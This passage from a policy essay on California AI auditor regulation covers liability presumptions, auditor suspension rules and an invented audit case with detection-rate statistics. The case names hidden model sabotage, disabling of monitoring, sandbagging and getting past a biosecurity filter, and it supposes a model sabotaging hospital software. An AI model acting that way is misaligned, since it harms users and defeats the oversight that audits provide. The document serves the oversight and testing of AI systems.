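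According to the committee's analysis, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care, which contrary evidence could overcome. The presumption might have changed little in many cases, because a person who sues for negligence must usually prove carelessness anyway.

The enacted wording, which lawmakers added in July 2026, is better than either alternative but leaves two gaps. It treats as relevant that someone performed an audit but does not mention the result, so a developer could try to benefit from an audit that went badly. It also covers any audit done to an "identified" standard, whether or not the state has approved the auditor. The Business Software Alliance points out that the law does not specify who formally identifies a standard, or how a court should tell whether that standard applies to a particular system.

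The Alliance is more worried that voluntary audits will become expected in practice. If courts consider audits, companies may buy them just to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* gave a similar warning about the 2025 bill, urging lawmakers not to create expectations too early. Under the enacted law, failure to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The Alliance wanted the same protection for companies that have no audit or decide not to hire a state-approved auditor.

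This fear is realistic, and courts could create such an expectation even without the clause. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned the crews. Few tugboats carried radios at the time, but the court thought a careful owner would have installed them.

Whether the expectation would be harmful depends on the company. It seems reasonable to expect an audit from a developer whose model might help someone build a biological weapon, but an audit could be a waste of money for a small business that uses AI to sort invoices. A better clause would tell courts to consider how dangerous the system was and whether a fit auditor was available. It would also let them consider an audit only for the conclusions the panel had allowed, and only alongside the auditor's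 detection rate.

### Suspending and removing auditors

A court admits an expert for one case, so it does not need a procedure for withdrawing the admission. If the expert's skills decline, the opposing lawyers can object in the next case, and the party offering the expert must prove again that the expert is fit to testify. But an auditor with a standing approval can keep working after its best staff leave or its tests become useless, unless somebody notices and acts.

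SB 813 tells California's agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation. They must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
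- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list omits outdated methods, which may be the most common reason an honest AI auditor becomes unfit. The 2025 bill included them, and its designations would have expired after three years. The enacted law sets no expiry date, but the agency could add one itself, along with a rule on outdated methods.

The 2025 bill would also have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's status if a system it had certified caused significant harm. Automatic revocation would be too harsh, since even an excellent auditor misses some flaws. An accident should lead to an investigation of whether the auditor did the work it promised.

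AB 1405, the registry law, lets the agency investigate complaints from the public and remove an auditor after giving it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. In the version on CalMatters, the agency can also refer violations to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. It must keep each complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, which lets it notice a pattern even if no single complaint is serious.

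The chance to fix the problem is fair for an auditor that failed to update a form, but it would be strange to let one that invented test results correct them and stay on the list. AB 1405 also does not mention temporary suspension, so an auditor under investigation for fraud could apparently keep working. The agency can write further regulations and should use them to allow immediate suspension when there is strong evidence of dishonesty or a serious leak.

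OSHA can revoke all or part of a laboratory's approval, but it first gives the laboratory a chance to answer or correct the alleged faults. If that fails, OSHA proposes revocation, which takes effect after 60 days unless the laboratory corrects the faults or asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge. ISHN, a workplace safety publication, reports that a laboratory called ARL lost its approval after it neither asked for a hearing nor adequately corrected its faults.

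At a revocation hearing, OSHA has to prove that the laboratory is unfit, whereas a new applicant has to prove that it is fit. Putting the burden on OSHA protects an established business from losing its income on weak evidence. But an AI agency might need months to prove that an auditor's methods had stopped working. An expiry date avoids this, because the auditor must prove its fitness again without anyone having to accuse it. OSHA's approvals last five years, which may suit products such as lawnmowers but is far too long for AI. Six months to a year would be more sensible.

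The state also needs a rule for earlier reports by an auditor that loses its approval. If the auditor lost it because two specialists resigned, its reports from before they left could remain valid. If it invented results or used a test that never worked, each developer that relied on its earlier reports should have to get a new audit.

### An invented application

The following case, including its names and numbers, is invented. Pellworth, an audit firm, applies on 5 March to test new models from a developer called Corvane. State law requires an independent test of each new model but allows the model's release before the test is finished. The panel therefore uses the "more likely than not" standard of proof.

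Pellworth wants to find out whether a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage code or disable its monitoring, and whether an outsider could get past Corvane's filter for questions about biological weapons. If Pellworth finds nothing, it plans to report that the model "has no hidden flaws and is safe to use".

The filing names six testers, who will spend 20 working days on each model. One of them worked at Corvane until four years ago and owns no shares in it. Corvane will supply $150,000 of free computing, which Pellworth may use only for the audit. The panel decides that Pellworth need only disclose these ties.

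The same six people took a blinded proficiency test when Pellworth applied for accreditation. The examiner gave them 20 models with planted flaws and 20 sound ones. They found 14 of the flaws and wrongly reported flaws in 2 of the sound models. To pass, the state required them to find at least 12 flaws and raise no more than 4 false alarms. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would pass only about 0.15 percent of the time. But a stricter state might have required 16 flaws and rejected Pellworth.

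The objector files a counter-case on 12 March, pointing out that Pellworth found just 4 of the 8 planted flaws that appeared only during long tasks, but 10 of the other 12. Corvane's customers mostly use its models for long tasks. The objector also notes that the proficiency test included no filters, so there is no evidence that Pellworth can test one.

### What a clean report would mean

The panel first calculates Pellworth's detection rate, which is 14 ÷ 20, or 70 percent, and its false alarm rate, which is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percent.

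The detection rate is uncertain because 20 flaws are a small sample. The 95 percent interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. If Pellworth's true rate were 46 percent, it would have about a 2.5 percent chance of finding 14 or more flaws, and if the rate were 88 percent, it would have about the same chance of finding 14 or fewer.

The panel also needs to know how common serious flaws are. Nobody has measured this, so it assumes that 10 percent of the systems Pellworth might audit have one. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be flawed and 900 sound. Pellworth would find 70 percent of the 100 flaws and raise false alarms on 10 percent of the 900 sound systems:

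| | Pellworth reports a flaw | Pellworth reports no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound systems | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 systems with clean reports, 30 are flawed. The chance that a system with a clean report has a serious flaw is therefore 30 ÷ 840, or about 3.6 percent. The general formula, where *b* is the share of systems with a flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, is:

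*b*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

At the low end of the interval, Pellworth would find 46 of the 100 flaws and miss 54. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would then be 54 ÷ (54 + 810), or about 6 percent.

A clean report is therefore useful, because it lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10 percent to about 4 or 6 percent. But it would still be wrong about once in 28 times, or once in 16 at the low end, which is far too often for Pellworth to say that a model has no hidden flaws.

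The result depends heavily on the assumed share of flawed systems. A clean report would leave about a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw if 1 percent of systems were flawed, and a 12.5 percent chance if 30 percent were. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the true chance could lie outside this range even if the assumed share is right.

Pellworth's warnings are less reliable than its clean reports. Of the 160 systems in which it reports a flaw, only 70, or about 44 percent, have one. More than half of its warnings would be false, even though it wrongly flags only one sound system in ten, because sound systems far outnumber flawed ones.

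### The panel's ruling

The panel rules on 23 March. It finds that Pellworth's test is more likely than not good enough to support a limited conclusion, since even at the low end of the interval the firm finds nearly half of the planted flaws. A refusal could also leave officials with only Corvane's own assessment for several more weeks. The panel approves Pellworth for the first question only, with these terms:

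- **Scope.** The six named testers may look for hidden sabotage in the models that Corvane releases before 30 September, as long as their methods and access stay the same. They may not test the filter.
- **Conclusions.** Pellworth may report what it found, but not that a model is safe or has no hidden flaws. If it suspects a flaw, it must demonstrate the behaviour before the state treats the flaw as an official finding.
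- **Detection rate.** Every report, and every summary that Corvane publishes, must include this statement next to the main result: "In a blinded test, Pellworth found 14 of 20 planted flaws (70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 46 to 88 percent) and wrongly reported flaws in 2 of 20 sound models. It found 4 of the 8 flaws that appeared only in long tasks."
- **Retest.** The approval ends on 30 September unless Pellworth has passed a new test by then, with 20 new flawed models and 20 sound ones. Half of the flaws must appear only in long tasks.

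The panel accepts the objector's point about long tasks but does not refuse the application on that ground. The test included only 8 long-task flaws, so Pellworth's true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. The retest should give a better estimate.

It should also narrow the overall range. If Pellworth again found 14 of 20 flaws, it would have found 28 of 40 in total, and the range would shrink to about 53 to 83 percent. A much larger test would be more precise but hard to justify, because at the pace of the team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment, even 40 models would take six people eight weeks.

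Corvane could reduce the remaining risk sooner by hiring a second auditor. If another firm had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently, two clean reports would lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.2 percent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because auditors with similar methods tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose Pellworth reports no flaw, and the model later sabotages a hospital's software. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate based on the audit could have defeated the injured patients' claims. Of the 840 systems with clean reports, the 30 flawed ones are the most likely to cause such harm, so the defence would mainly have protected developers when the auditor was wrong. Under the clause California enacted, the court could consider the fact that Corvane had commissioned the audit, if the audit followed an identified standard. The patients' lawyers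 could reply that Pellworth had missed 6 of the 20 planted flaws.
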